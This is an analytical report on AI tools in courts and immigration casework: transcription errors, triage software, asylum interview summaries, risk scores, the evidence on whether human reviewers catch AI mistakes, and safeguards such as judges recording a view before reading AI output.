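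Some newer systems make a different mistake, which is harder to spot because it reads well. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) reports that about 1% of transcriptions by OpenAI's Whisper contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. This happened somewhat more often with speakers who had aphasia, a language disorder, and long pauses seemed to be part of the reason. People describing a detention may also pause a lot, although the study didn't test asylum interviews.

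Translation errors can also change the outcome of a case. In 2023 the news site Rest of World described a Pashto-speaking woman whose asylum claim a US court had rejected because her written statement contradicted her interviews. In the interviews she said she had gone through a particular event alone, but the statement suggested that other people were with her. A volunteer translator later found that an automated tool had caused the discrepancy by changing "I" to "we". The judge had noticed a real discrepancy between two documents and drawn a fairly ordinary conclusion about her honesty.

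That case shows how this can happen, but one case can't show how often it does. Court statistics don't help much. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that since fiscal 2000, judges in Philadelphia's immigration court have denied asylum to about 62% of applicants who don't speak English, compared with 51% of those who do. Bad interpreting may explain some of the gap, but English speakers also come from different countries and may find it easier to get a good lawyer. A second interpreter could provide much better evidence by listening to a random sample of recorded hearings and counting the mistakes that bear on a disputed fact.

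### Sorting files before anyone reads them

Triage can change the outcome of a case by changing how closely an official examines it. For several years the UK's Home Office used a "streaming tool" to rate visa applications green, amber or red, partly based on the applicant's nationality. An official still decided every application, but red ones got closer scrutiny and took longer than green ones. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a campaigning charity, took the department to court with the legal group Foxglove, arguing that the tool was discriminatory. The Home Office stopped using the tool in August 2020, before a hearing, and promised to redesign it without accepting the allegations.

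An invented example shows how the sorting could do harm. Suppose that, for each of two nationalities, 10 in every 100 applications contain an inconsistency that could justify a refusal. A quick check finds 2 of the 10, and a thorough check finds 8. If the tool sends one nationality for quick checks and the other for thorough ones, officials will refuse 2% of the first group and 8% of the second, even though inconsistencies are equally common in both. Each refusal might still be correct on its own terms. If the department then feeds its refusal rates back into the tool, the higher rate will count as fresh evidence that the second nationality is risky. The campaigners said that the actual tool was part of this kind of feedback loop.

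In 2018, Canada's immigration department began sorting online visitor visa applications from China and India with software that can't refuse anyone. It later extended the system to other countries. The software uses rules derived partly from officers' past decisions to pick out straightforward applications, and it approves these on eligibility, which includes whether the visitor is likely to leave on time. An officer still checks these applications for security and criminal problems. Officers fully assess all other applications.

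Letting only officers refuse applications removes the most obvious danger. But two equally genuine visitors can still have different chances, because the software has already approved one's eligibility while the other has to persuade an officer who may be tired or sceptical. The difference is also hard to challenge. An unsuccessful applicant will get the officer's reasons for refusal, which may be sound, but they won't include the fact that the software approved the eligibility of someone with the same bank balance and a more familiar travel history.

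The sorting would be easier to judge if the department sent a random sample of the straightforward files for full assessment without telling officers which ones they were. If officers refused those files at about the same rate as the rest, the sorting would be giving some people an easier test even though their cases were no easier.

### Summaries of interviews

The best evidence on summaries comes from the pilot of the Home Office's asylum tool, described earlier. Officials in two decision-making units, which the department chose because they were available, logged their own times for 334 cases with summaries and 95 without. The department analysed survey responses from only 26 people. Of these, 77% found that a summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information.

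None of the officials interviewed felt that a summary had influenced their decisions. The Home Office counts this in the tool's favour, but it is weak evidence. Officials can't notice that a fact is missing if they never saw it, so K's caseworker would also have reported no influence.

The 23-minute saving is the difference between about 72 minutes with a transcript and about 49 with an AI summary. Ministers also insist that officials read everything. In *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, Illingworth (2026) sees a contradiction, because he thinks the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the transcript. That claim is slightly too strong. Someone who already knows the outline of a story can read the full version faster without skipping any of it, and 49 minutes is about enough for 50 pages. But officials may also have skipped pages, and the published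 evaluation doesn't report which parts they read.

The department tested its search tool for country policy notes separately, with 50 officials using it and 30 working without it. The tool saved an average of 37 minutes a case, 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. Users said it gave enough information and references for 82% of their queries, but only 54% wanted to keep using it. A search tool can mislead in much the way a summary can. If K's caseworker asked about the risk to union organisers and received a passage about national leaders, the caseworker might never reach the paragraph about local ones. The designers tried to prevent this by requiring officials to open the full note.

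All asylum caseworkers had the search tool by July 2025. The summary tool became operational on 27 April 2026, according to Norris, who was then the minister responsible. Specialists had screened every summary in the pilot, but now checked only a sample. The reassuring finding about decision quality therefore comes from a system with more checking than the one the department introduced.

Between April and July 2026, specialists checked a sample of 203 summaries and 22% failed, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. In a further review of 56 summaries, 30 failed. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, the campaign group's own account of its six-month investigation, treats these results as worse than the pilot's 9% error rate.

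It may be worse, but the two figures measure different things. The pilot's figure includes summaries with missing information. After the launch, according to Illingworth, a summary failed if the specialists judged it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or gave it a very low score for factual consistency. They also scored whether it left out the most important facts, but a bad score for that couldn't make it fail. So the 22% may include some useless but harmless summaries and exclude some dangerously incomplete ones. K's summary might well have passed, because everything in it is true and it gives a caseworker a clear idea of the case.

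Open Rights Group also objects that the 203 checks covered only about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases. This objection is weaker than it seems, because if the sample was random, 203 summaries are enough to put the overall failure rate between about 16% and 28%, however many cases there were. But they are far too few to show whether the tool does worse with, say, interviews conducted through a Tigrinya interpreter. Sampling also doesn't correct errors in the summaries nobody checked. Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a special inbox, but it received only seven reports in four months.

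The search tool now gets even less attention. In April, Norris told Parliament that specialists were still testing it. By August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had stopped, according to Electronic Immigration Network.

The tools don't appear to have led to a court case so far, perhaps partly because the Home Office still doesn't tell claimants about them. The lawyers who advised Open Rights Group in March 2026 thought the Home Office was probably acting unlawfully by not following the government's own guidance on AI, and that it might breach data protection law if applicants couldn't correct inaccurate summaries. The independent inspector of borders and immigration has asked the group for more information while planning next year's inspections, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).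 The Home Office again described the tools as an aid to caseworkers.

### What summaries leave out or change

Other research looks more directly at how AI summaries distort their sources, and Sam Rickman's *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025) is the closest to K's situation. Rickman took real case notes about 617 older people receiving social care in England, switched the person's gender in a copy of each, and had language models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma used words such as "disabled" and "complex" more often for men, and tended to play down the needs of women whose notes were otherwise identical. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference.

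A council that used a biased model could therefore give women less care even if every statement in their files were true. Caseworkers probably wouldn't notice, because each sees only one version of a person's notes. Rickman found the pattern only by comparing thousands of pairs. The Llama 3 result means that AI summaries don't have to be biased in this way and that a buyer could test for the bias.

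*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) reports a subtler change. Across 4,900 summaries of scientific texts, ten models often turned a limited finding into a broad one. In a comparison with summaries written by people, the AI summaries were nearly five times as likely to do this. An asylum summary could go wrong in the same way. If K said that the police "sometimes" released union members within a day, and the summary dropped "sometimes", her fear of a long detention would look exaggerated.

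Both studies tested models that newer ones have since replaced, and neither measured whether the distortions changed a decision. There seems to be much less research on chronologies, which can mislead through gaps such as K's seven empty weeks.

### Adding up the payments

Reconciling payment records is clerical work, but the result can affect who wins a case. In August 2026 a South African judge, J Wentzel-Thompson, decided *Absa Bank v Masina*, in which the bank wanted to repossess a Mercedes because the buyer, Masina, was R98,204.30 behind with his payments. Masina argued that he had made manual payments after a debit order stopped, and that the bank had never credited them. The judge asked ChatGPT to reconcile his records with the bank's ledger. She concluded that the bank had credited the payments and ordered him to return the car. *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* (Mawson,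 2026) reports that she disclosed her use of ChatGPT in the judgment and wrote that she had "interrogated this reconciliation" and was satisfied that it was accurate.

Masina's defence depended on whether the bank had credited the payments, so the reconciliation was central to the case. Reconciling two sets of records involves deciding which entries refer to the same payment, as well as adding them up. Suppose a borrower's records show payments of R6,000 on 1 March and 4 March, while the bank's ledger shows only the one on 4 March. A program could treat the borrower's two entries as one payment recorded twice, or it could report that a payment is missing. The borrower owes R6,000 more on the first reading than on the second, and arithmetic cannot show which is right. Someone has to look at the bank statement or decide whom to believe. Robodebt had a similar problem, since its sums could be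 correct while the assumption behind them was false.

Nothing suggests that Wentzel-Thompson's reconciliation was wrong, and she handled it better than most of the judges described earlier. She said what she had done, checked the result and set it out in the judgment, so Masina could check it line by line and appeal if a payment was missing. It would have been even better for him if she had sent it to both sides before deciding. Either side could have found a mismatched payment in an afternoon, without compromising her independence.

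The check also has to use a source other than the chatbot. In another South African case, *Mavundla v MEC*, a judge tested ChatGPT by entering a doubtful citation from one side's papers. ChatGPT wrongly confirmed that the case existed and was relevant. Models have improved a great deal since that judgment in January 2025, but asking a tool whether its own reconciliation is right is still much less reliable than checking the original records.

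### A rough estimate

For transcripts, summaries and calculations, a simple formula shows how a small error rate can turn into changed results:

cases changed = cases × rate of material error × share missed on review × share of missed errors that alter the result

A material error here means one that affects something the decision could depend on. If a tool makes a material error in 5% of 10,000 cases, it makes 500 such errors. If reviewers miss 40% of those, 200 remain, and if 25% of the remaining errors change the result, 50 people get a different decision. These percentages are illustrative, and no published study reports all three for any court or agency.

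Changing the inputs shows which of them are worth arguing about.

| Illustrative scenario, 10,000 cases | Material errors | Missed on review | Missed errors that alter the result | Cases changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 40% | 25% | 50 |
| Reviewers read more carefully | 5% | 20% | 25% | 25 |
| Better tool, same review | 2% | 40% | 25% | 20 |
| Better tool, but reviewers trust it more | 2% | 80% | 25% | 40 |
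| Mostly close cases | 5% | 40% | 50% | 100 |

An improved tool could lose much of its benefit if people stop checking it. The last row matters for asylum, where a decision often depends on one or two facts that affect whether someone is believed. In a claim with overwhelming evidence on one side, even a bad summary might not change the outcome.

By the same formula, at the starting rate of 50 in 10,000, the 334 cases with summaries in the Home Office's pilot would have contained fewer than two changed decisions. The department also checked the quality of only some of its decisions. The pilot would therefore probably not have found any harm, even if the tool was unsafe.

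Overall grant rates wouldn't reveal the problem either. If 25 of the 50 people wrongly lost and the other 25 wrongly won, the grant rate would stay the same. A court would have to recheck individual cases to find the errors.

The overall rate of missed errors also combines types of error that reviewers may catch at different rates. Suppose the 500 errors consist of 300 false statements and 200 omissions. Reviewers might miss only 20% of the false statements, because these contradict the transcript, but 70% of the omissions. They would then miss 60 false statements and 140 omissions, which is still 200 errors, or 40% overall. But since most of the missed errors are now omissions, making each sentence of the summaries more accurate would leave most of them in place.

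Assignment and triage can change results without any error for a reviewer to catch, so they don't fit the formula. The effect of assignment depends on how much the judges differ, and the effect of triage depends on how much more closely an official examines one pile than another. Reassigning 61 Colombian cases from one of the two Miami judges to the other would have changed about 50 results, as many as the formula gives in 10,000.

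### Human clerks and caseworkers

All of this would be a weak argument against AI if people did the same work just as badly, and people make many errors in asylum casework. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), the UK inspector's report, gives quality scores for 3,040 decisions sampled between November 2024 and October 2025, before the summary tool's general launch. Reviewers rated 54% satisfactory and found significant or serious errors in another 40%, though the outcome in those cases was probably right. The remaining 186 decisions (6%) fell into the lowest category, which mainly covers decisions whose outcome was probably wrong but also includes serious errors on matters such as safeguarding.

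So the human system may have been producing up to 600 wrong outcomes in every 10,000 decisions, compared with 50 in the formula's illustration. The comparison is not quite fair to the caseworkers, because the 6% covers every way a decision can go wrong, including bad interviews and misread law. A summary tool wouldn't prevent most of those errors, and its own errors might add to them.

Some human errors closely resemble those that people fear from AI. Inspectors who read case files found that officials had failed to explore important facts and had even asked applicants to limit their answers. In a recent six-month period, more than half of the interviews overran the two hours the department had allotted. K's caseworker might therefore have cut her off before she mentioned the hospital, in which case it would have been missing from the transcript before anyone summarized it.

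The quality scores may be unreliable. The Home Office calculated that 62% of decisions were satisfactory over the same period, and the inspectors couldn't reconcile this with their own figure of 54%. When senior caseworkers checked the specialists who do the scoring, they found only 38% of the sampled assessments of decisions satisfactory. Specialists also judge the AI summaries, so the 22% failure rate may be equally unreliable.

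A fair test would compare the tool with a person doing the same task. The department could have experienced caseworkers write one-page summaries of 200 transcripts, have the tool summarise the same 200, and ask reviewers who don't know which is which to count the important facts missing from each. No such test appears to have been published for asylum interviews. The closest is Peters and Chin-Yee's study of scientific summaries, in which people did better.

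A tool and a clerk with the same error rate would still not be equally harmful. One careless clerk affects the files on one desk, and colleagues may learn to double-check that clerk's work. A tool that tends to leave relatives' illnesses out of a story about police detention, because they look like a side issue, would do so in every office in the country at once. The tool could also be quicker to fix, since one change to its instructions might restore those illnesses to every summary, whereas retraining hundreds of caseworkers takes months. About 42% of the department's asylum decision-makers left in the year to May 2025, so many of those it retrained would soon be gone. But somebody has to notice the pattern first, and the claimants, who are most likely to recognise it, never see the summaries.

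## Do human reviewers correct what the AI gives them?

Claimants rarely see the AI summaries in their files, so the official or judge who reads a summary is usually the only person who can correct it. Almost every rule described so far relies on that person to notice mistakes.

Whether human review works depends on how often reviewers accept a tool's output when it is right and how often they reject it when it is wrong. Williams points out that researchers have measured both rates for decades in cockpits, control rooms and clinics. For courts and agencies, researchers usually report only how often the final decision matches the tool's advice. That is easier to count, but harder to interpret because it doesn't separate good advice from bad.

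### Judges often ignore risk scores

Most of the evidence about judges concerns risk scores, which estimate how likely a person is to miss a court date or commit another crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed studies of such scores in pretrial, sentencing and parole decisions. They conclude that the scores have had at most modest effects, that judges often override them, and that nothing so far suggests over-reliance. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing score declined over time, although judges might have been expected to grow complacent.

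Their search wasn't exhaustive, and most of the studies come from the United States. Some of the results are also slightly larger than "modest" suggests. One meta-analysis they cite combined 22 observational studies and found an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration. If courts would jail 40% of defendants without a score, that ratio implies they would jail about 30% with one, which is a large change for the ten people in every hundred who avoid jail. However, more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so the true effect could be much smaller.

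Still, these studies are good evidence that judges often don't follow the scores they see, although critics of AI in courts sometimes write as if people automatically follow a machine's output. A score didn't necessarily decide a case just because the judge had seen it.

Reviewers who override the AI don't always correct it. In the Virginia study, judges who departed from the score tended to give Black defendants longer sentences, which suggests that some overrides added a bias. Another study in the review covered 62 judges, some of whom made better decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. Those who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of whether someone will misbehave before trial. A high override rate can therefore reflect good judgment or prejudice.

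### The Dane County trial

The most carefully designed test took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, a judge there holds a short hearing to decide whether the person can go free on a signed promise to return (a signature bond) or must first deposit cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses the person's age and eight facts about their criminal history to score, from 1 to 6, the risk that they will miss a court date and the risk that they will commit a new crime. It also flags a risk of violent crime. A local formula turns these results into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail.

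From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the score in every case but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, explain that a clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, so prosecutors couldn't steer a case into either group. With or without the printout, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. Lawyers sometimes added information about the defendant's job, family or ties to the area.

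In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report interim results for 1,891 people. Judges' decisions matched the tool's recommendation in 69.9% of cases when they hadn't seen it and 75.5% when they had. On balance, seeing the recommendation changed roughly one decision in 18 to match it. The standard error was 2 percentage points, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 10 points.

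It is harder to tell whether the decisions got better, because when a judge demands cash bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done under a signature bond. Randomisation partly solves this problem. It made the two groups of arrested people alike on average, so the researchers could estimate the difference in judges' error rates without knowing either rate. They found no significant difference.

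Following the tool's recommendations would have produced worse results than the judges' own decisions, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have stayed out of trouble. Judges were right not to follow it automatically, but the researchers found no clear sign that they knew which recommendations to reject. The trial is stronger evidence that judges resist a mediocre tool than that they correct its errors.

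One county can't represent every court, and an experiment's result also depends on how the judges in it respond to advice. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) explores this problem by adding simulated judges with various biases to the Dane County data.

### A small effect that cancels out

Judges in Dane County demanded cash bail in about 25% of cases with or without the printout, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call a null result. But the case counts suggest that the printout changed individual decisions. It made judges stricter with people for whom it recommended cash bail and more lenient with the others, and the two shifts cancelled out in the total. Some people therefore had to pay for their release because of the printout, while others went free because of it.

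In a newer and larger trial, the shifts did not cancel. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which used the same tool and covered 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. Judges made the first decision online from the written file, without a hearing. The table gives percentages calculated from the published results of both trials.

| | Dane County, score hidden | Dane County, score shown | Utah, score hidden | Utah, score shown |
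|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |
| No cash bail, all cases | 75% | 74% | 18% | 24% |
| No cash bail when the tool recommended release without it | 85% | 89% | 20% | 28% |
| No cash bail in the other cases | 57% | 48% | 15% | 16% |

The score raised agreement by about six percentage points in both places. In Utah, though, the tool recommended release without cash bail in about two-thirds of cases, far more often than judges granted it, so nearly all the change was toward release without cash bail. In every 1,000 cases, about 53 more people avoided cash bail, though some of them stayed in jail for other reasons, such as an immigration hold.

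Whether the Utah judges decided better with the score depends on how one weighs the harm of cash bail against the crimes it might prevent. Their decisions moved towards the tool's recommendations, even though they still disagreed with them more than half the time. A court that used the same score to justify more detention could see a similar shift towards detention, and its judges could still truthfully report that they often overruled the tool.

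### Catalonia's 95%

Prison staff in Catalonia appear to disagree with their tool much less often. Since 2009, they have used RisCanvi to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) explains that the tool combines 43 factors, such as a prisoner's education and age at first offence, into a low, medium or high risk. About a hundred staff act as validators and decide whether to accept the result. Jordi Camps, a Catalan justice official, says in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* that the validators' decisions match the algorithm's in "95% of cases, if not more".

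Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, concludes from such figures that staff mostly accept the result by default. Martínez Cristóbal, who studied RisCanvi and a Spanish tool for assessing the risk of gender violence, argues that automation bias and institutional caution lead professionals to set aside their own judgment. He relies on legal texts, technical evaluations and official documents, so he can explain why staff might defer but can't measure how often they do.

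The 95% is limited evidence of deference, for the same reason as the 97% at R's agency. If RisCanvi rated nine in ten prisoners as low risk, validators could accept all of those ratings, reject half of the others and still accept 95% overall. The official gave only an overall figure, which doesn't rule this out.

Staff may also agree with the software so often because they would have reached the same conclusion on their own. Castillo Ocaranza, a researcher who has studied RisCanvi for years, says it is about as accurate as human experts but tends to be more lenient. If staff working alone would rate more prisoners as dangerous, yet they almost always agree with the tool, some of them are probably deferring to it, which may help the prisoners in those cases.

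If validators change only 5% of the results, they can't correct more than 5% of them, however careful they are. RisCanvi is wrong much more often than that. Singh and Castillo cite external audits that found it missed many people who later reoffended, and that its false alarms fell unevenly on Spanish and foreign prisoners. Some of these errors were unavoidable, since some people reoffend for reasons that arise after their release. But Singh and Castillo built significantly more accurate models from the records of about 17,500 releases, using the same kind of information, so at least some of the errors were avoidable.

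The judge who considers parole comes later in the process and may have even less chance of catching a mistake. Euronews (2024) reported that RisCanvi's conclusions go into the report the judge receives. A judge who reads that the software and the prison staff both rated someone as dangerous may reasonably count two opinions, even if there is only one because the staff accepted the software's rating by default.

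*A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) gives a better idea of how professionals respond to RisCanvi. The experiment tested a machine-learning version of the tool on online workers, on students and practitioners of data science, criminology and social work, and on people who use the real system. Participants read facts about a released prisoner, predicted whether the person would return to prison within two years, saw the algorithm's estimate and could then revise their answer. They moved towards the algorithm's estimate, and their accuracy improved slightly. One of the researchers helped create RisCanvi, but the result is plausible and fits earlier studies.

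So people can be right to move their judgement closer to the AI's output. This is a problem when the AI is wrong, and an average over all cases doesn't show how people behave when it is.

### Irrelevant numbers and wrong advice

Experiments on anchoring avoid that difficulty by giving people a number they should plainly ignore. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack asked German legal professionals to sentence a fictional shoplifter. Participants first rolled a pair of dice, which the researchers had loaded to total either 3 or 9, and said whether the sentence should be longer or shorter than that number of months. Those who rolled 3 chose 5.3 months on average and those who rolled 9 chose 7.8, and experience didn't reduce the effect.

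In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich found something similar among sitting judges. They gave 167 US federal magistrate judges short invented cases, including one in which the judges had to set damages for a badly injured man. Some judges first ruled on a meritless motion claiming that the case was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for that court. They awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 among judges who hadn't seen the motion, so it apparently reduced the average award by 29%.

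Dice can change a judge's sentence by almost half, while a scientific risk score barely changes bail decisions. This is probably partly because the dice experiments used short, invented cases in which the judges had little else to go on and nobody went to prison. The type of number also matters. A loaded die gives a possible sentence in months, which the law offers no exact answer to compare with, whereas a PSA score of 4 isn't a possible bail decision, so the judge still has to work out what to do with it. An AI draft that proposes a particular sentence or award would be closer to the dice in this respect.

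The evidence on automation bias outside courts is mixed. In a 2012 review of healthcare studies, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt estimated that clinicians were 26% more likely to decide wrongly when a computer gave them wrong advice than when they had no advice. The best experiments on public administration are Dutch. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) gave participants a prediction and told them it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. Across two studies of citizens (605 and 904 people) and one of 1,345 civil servants, they found no sign that people followed the algorithm more than the expert.

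That is evidence against the idea that officials can't resist a computer's advice. But the civil servants took part shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm that had wrongly labelled parents as benefit cheats, so they may have been unusually wary. The comparison was also with a human expert, whose advice people often follow, so a caseworker who trusts the computer no more than the expert can still accept a wrong answer.

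### Why a draft isn't like a score

None of these studies gave the decision-maker a document to sign. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explicitly excluded AI drafting from their review, so its reassuring conclusion doesn't cover drafts. There are good reasons to expect a draft to influence the decision-maker more than a score does.

One is the work it takes to disagree. A Dane County judge who thought the recommendation was wrong could put the printout aside without adding to their work, because it hadn't saved them any. A judge who disagrees with a ten-page draft dismissing K's appeal has to write a replacement, perhaps with another hearing the next day.

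A draft also gives reasons for its result. If a bail judge learns that a man with a high score has just started a steady job, the judge can decide that the job matters more without having to rebut an argument. But a draft dismissing K's appeal would explain why her seven-week delay undermines her account, why the country reports don't help her and why an earlier case points the same way. Those reasons might all be plausible, and the judge would need a reason to reject them. If it was hard to find one, the judge might take that as a sign that the draft is right.

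Summaries and drafts also select the facts. The PSA printout supplemented the police affidavit and what the lawyers said. An AI summary can replace the material it describes, so even a judge who distrusts computers and overrides half their recommendations might never learn about the hospital if the summary leaves it out.

Text has one advantage over a number because it gives the reviewer specific claims to check. The caseworker in R's benefit case can't tell from a fraud score of 91 what to check. If the program had written "undeclared monthly income from her brother", the caseworker might have asked whether the money was a loan. A written explanation could make false or careless statements easier to catch, though it doesn't help reviewers notice omissions.

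### Experiments with generative AI

The few relevant experiments with generative AI mostly involve students, doctors and members of the public. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues randomly assigned 127 American law students to do legal tasks with a reasoning model from OpenAI, with a specialist legal tool or without AI. Both tools made the students much more productive on most tasks and often improved their work. But students using the OpenAI model handed in some invented material that they had failed to catch. Those using the specialist tool, which retrieved real sources, handed in about as much invented material as students without AI. At least with invented sources, a better tool seems to have helped more than asking people to be careful.

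A trial with doctors comes closer to measuring correction, because the researchers planted errors in the AI's advice. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI, six written cases with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the errors were in the advice on three of the six cases. This group scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the group that got only sound advice. If the whole difference came from the three cases with bad advice, the first group scored about 62% on those. They therefore caught much of the bad advice but also accepted much of it, despite their medical training and the course.

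Drafting with AI can change what people think as well as what they write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. They were more likely to argue for that side, and in a later survey their opinions had shifted towards it. Social media differs greatly from asylum law, and judges have training and a duty to be impartial. Still, the result casts some doubt on the formula that a judge may delegate drafting but not judgment, because these writers did not fully separate the two.

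The models in these experiments are already old. Newer ones make fewer mistakes, though reviewers may then check them less carefully.

### What changes the result

Of the factors a court could easily control, the most important seems to be whether reviewers form their own judgment before seeing the AI's. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo et al., 2024), participants judged defendants in a series of invented crimes with help from what they believed was an AI system. When the system was wrong, participants made more mistakes if they saw its answer before giving their own than if they saw it afterwards. This supports Birss's view that AI summaries are safe when the judge already knows the text.

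Committing to a view before seeing the AI's answer protects a judge's independence, but it can also make a correct warning less effective. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI assistance. Those who recorded their own answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. Similarly, a judge who has already decided that K is lying might dismiss an AI note pointing to page 31.

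Workload probably has the opposite effect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list it, along with thinking style, among the factors that affect how people respond to automated advice. In 2023, the boards that decide on classification and leave in Catalan prisons made about 870 such decisions a week. Spread over several prisons, that may still leave a few minutes for a typical case. In that time, a reviewer can check whether a rating looks odd but can't reconstruct 43 factors. There is very little evidence about how much time a legal reviewer needs to check effectively, and the bail trials didn't vary that time.

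Expertise helps, but even experienced reviewers often follow wrong suggestions. In Portela and colleagues' study, participants with relevant training predicted better than online workers. In Dratsch and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), 27 radiologists classified breast scans with help from a supposed AI system. When its suggestion was correct, all groups got about 80% right. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists got only 20% right and the most experienced about 45%.

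Berlit's doubt that judges' experience helps them much with AI material also seems reasonable, because judges get so little feedback. Radiologists eventually learn from a biopsy whether they were right, but a judge who wrongly disbelieves K may never find out.

### The missing evidence about judges

No published experiment appears to have given sitting judges AI summaries or drafts with known errors and counted how many they caught. The bail trials gave real judges scores rather than text, the anchoring studies tested real judges without AI, and the experiments with generative AI tested people who weren't judges. Williams argues more broadly that existing studies of legal AI measure how often particular tools fail, but not how serious the failures are or how likely a reviewer is to notice them.

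Courts are already using AI without this evidence. *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) describes a system in Shenzhen, China, that covers 85 steps of the court process and handles almost all civil and commercial cases. The paper lists over-reliance and unclear responsibility among the main concerns there, but gives no figure for how often judges correct the system's output.

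Researchers could fill at least part of the gap without putting a real litigant at risk. They could give a few hundred judges the same invented asylum file. One group would also get a complete summary, another would get a summary that leaves out the hospital, and the rest would get no summary. If judges with the faulty summary dismissed the appeal no more often than the others, that would be good evidence that they read page 31 and gave it proper weight. The bail trials were harder to organise, since they took place in working courts and affected thousands of people who had just been arrested.

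## What would keep the decision in human hands?

Courts mostly protect litigants with procedural rules because nobody has measured how well judges correct AI summaries and drafts. Williams calls this a category error because New York's legal institutions, lacking error rates for the tools, prescribed training, checklists and human review instead. The same criticism applies to many of the safeguards that judges, lawyers and researchers have proposed, though a few of those safeguards would also produce some of the missing evidence.

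### Deciding before the AI does

The most promising safeguard is for judges to record a provisional view before they see the AI's output. K's judge would read the file, write a few sentences on whether her account is credible and why, and only then open a summary or draft. This protects against anchoring, and the experiments described earlier give it moderate support, although none tested judges and one suggested that people who commit first also resist correct advice. Birss already works in this order. According to Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026), he uploads a judgment to the judiciary's secure chatbot only after he has finished writing it, and he hinted that having AI write rulings from scratch would go too far.

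The main drawback is that the AI would mostly save the judge writing, and little reading. The note could also become a formality, because a judge in a hurry could read one page and type "not credible, delay". Requiring the best evidence on each side, with page numbers, would make that harder, because the judge would have to look for K's explanation before deciding that she had none.

Spain allows a tool to draft only when the judge asks. This rule takes almost no effort to follow, but a judge who is behind with work may ask every time, and nobody appears to have tested whether the rule changes anything. The rule would be stronger if the software released a draft only after the judge had entered the result and the main reasons.

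Neither rule helps a judge who has no time to read. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, says that human overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule (reported by Hindi (2025), in *Green*). Lord Briggs, a UK Supreme Court judge, mentions a study that found Brazilian judges give an average of nine decisions per working day (Briggs (2026), in *AI and Civil Justice*). In an eight-hour day, that leaves 53 minutes for each decision, including any hearing. By comparison, officials in the Home Office's pilot took about 72 minutes to review one asylum interview without a summary.

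Protected reading time would mean that a court works out how long a file takes to read and counts those hours in a judge's workload before assigning more cases. A duty to read means little if the timetable makes reading impossible. Suppose a tribunal has 1,000 appeals like K's, and its judges would otherwise spend 20 minutes on each transcript. Giving them 72 minutes would add about 870 hours, or roughly half of one judge's working year. Other appellants would wait a little longer, but that seems acceptable when 1,000 asylum decisions are at stake. No trial appears to have tested how many more errors judges would catch with the extra time.

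### Letting other people check

The tribunal could show K the summary, because she is the person most likely to notice that the hospital is missing from it. Birss (2024), in *Future Visions of Justice*, suggested that courts could share AI summaries with the parties as part of the hearing. He also argued that small inaccuracies don't matter much, because a summary only helps the judge begin to understand the case and is no longer relevant once the judge has listened to both sides. He compared a good summary to "lossy compression", which phone calls use to save data by dropping part of the sound of a voice.

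That is persuasive for a hearing with good lawyers on both sides. It is less persuasive if K has no lawyer, because she may not realise that the seven weeks worry the judge and may never mention the hospital. It doesn't work at all for cases that a judge decides on paper. Sending the parties the summary a week earlier would deal with both problems. It would also lead to some arguments about wording, which the court could limit to a page. Announcing only that the judge "used AI" would achieve much less, because K can't correct a summary she hasn't seen.

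Not every use of AI needs to be disclosed. In *Seven key insights*, Lee (2025) quotes Birss, who thinks expert witnesses needn't mention a tool they used only to find potentially relevant documents, but must disclose it if they go on to state that no other document in the collection is important. The same distinction would suit judges, because a claim that no other document matters depends on how the collection was searched.

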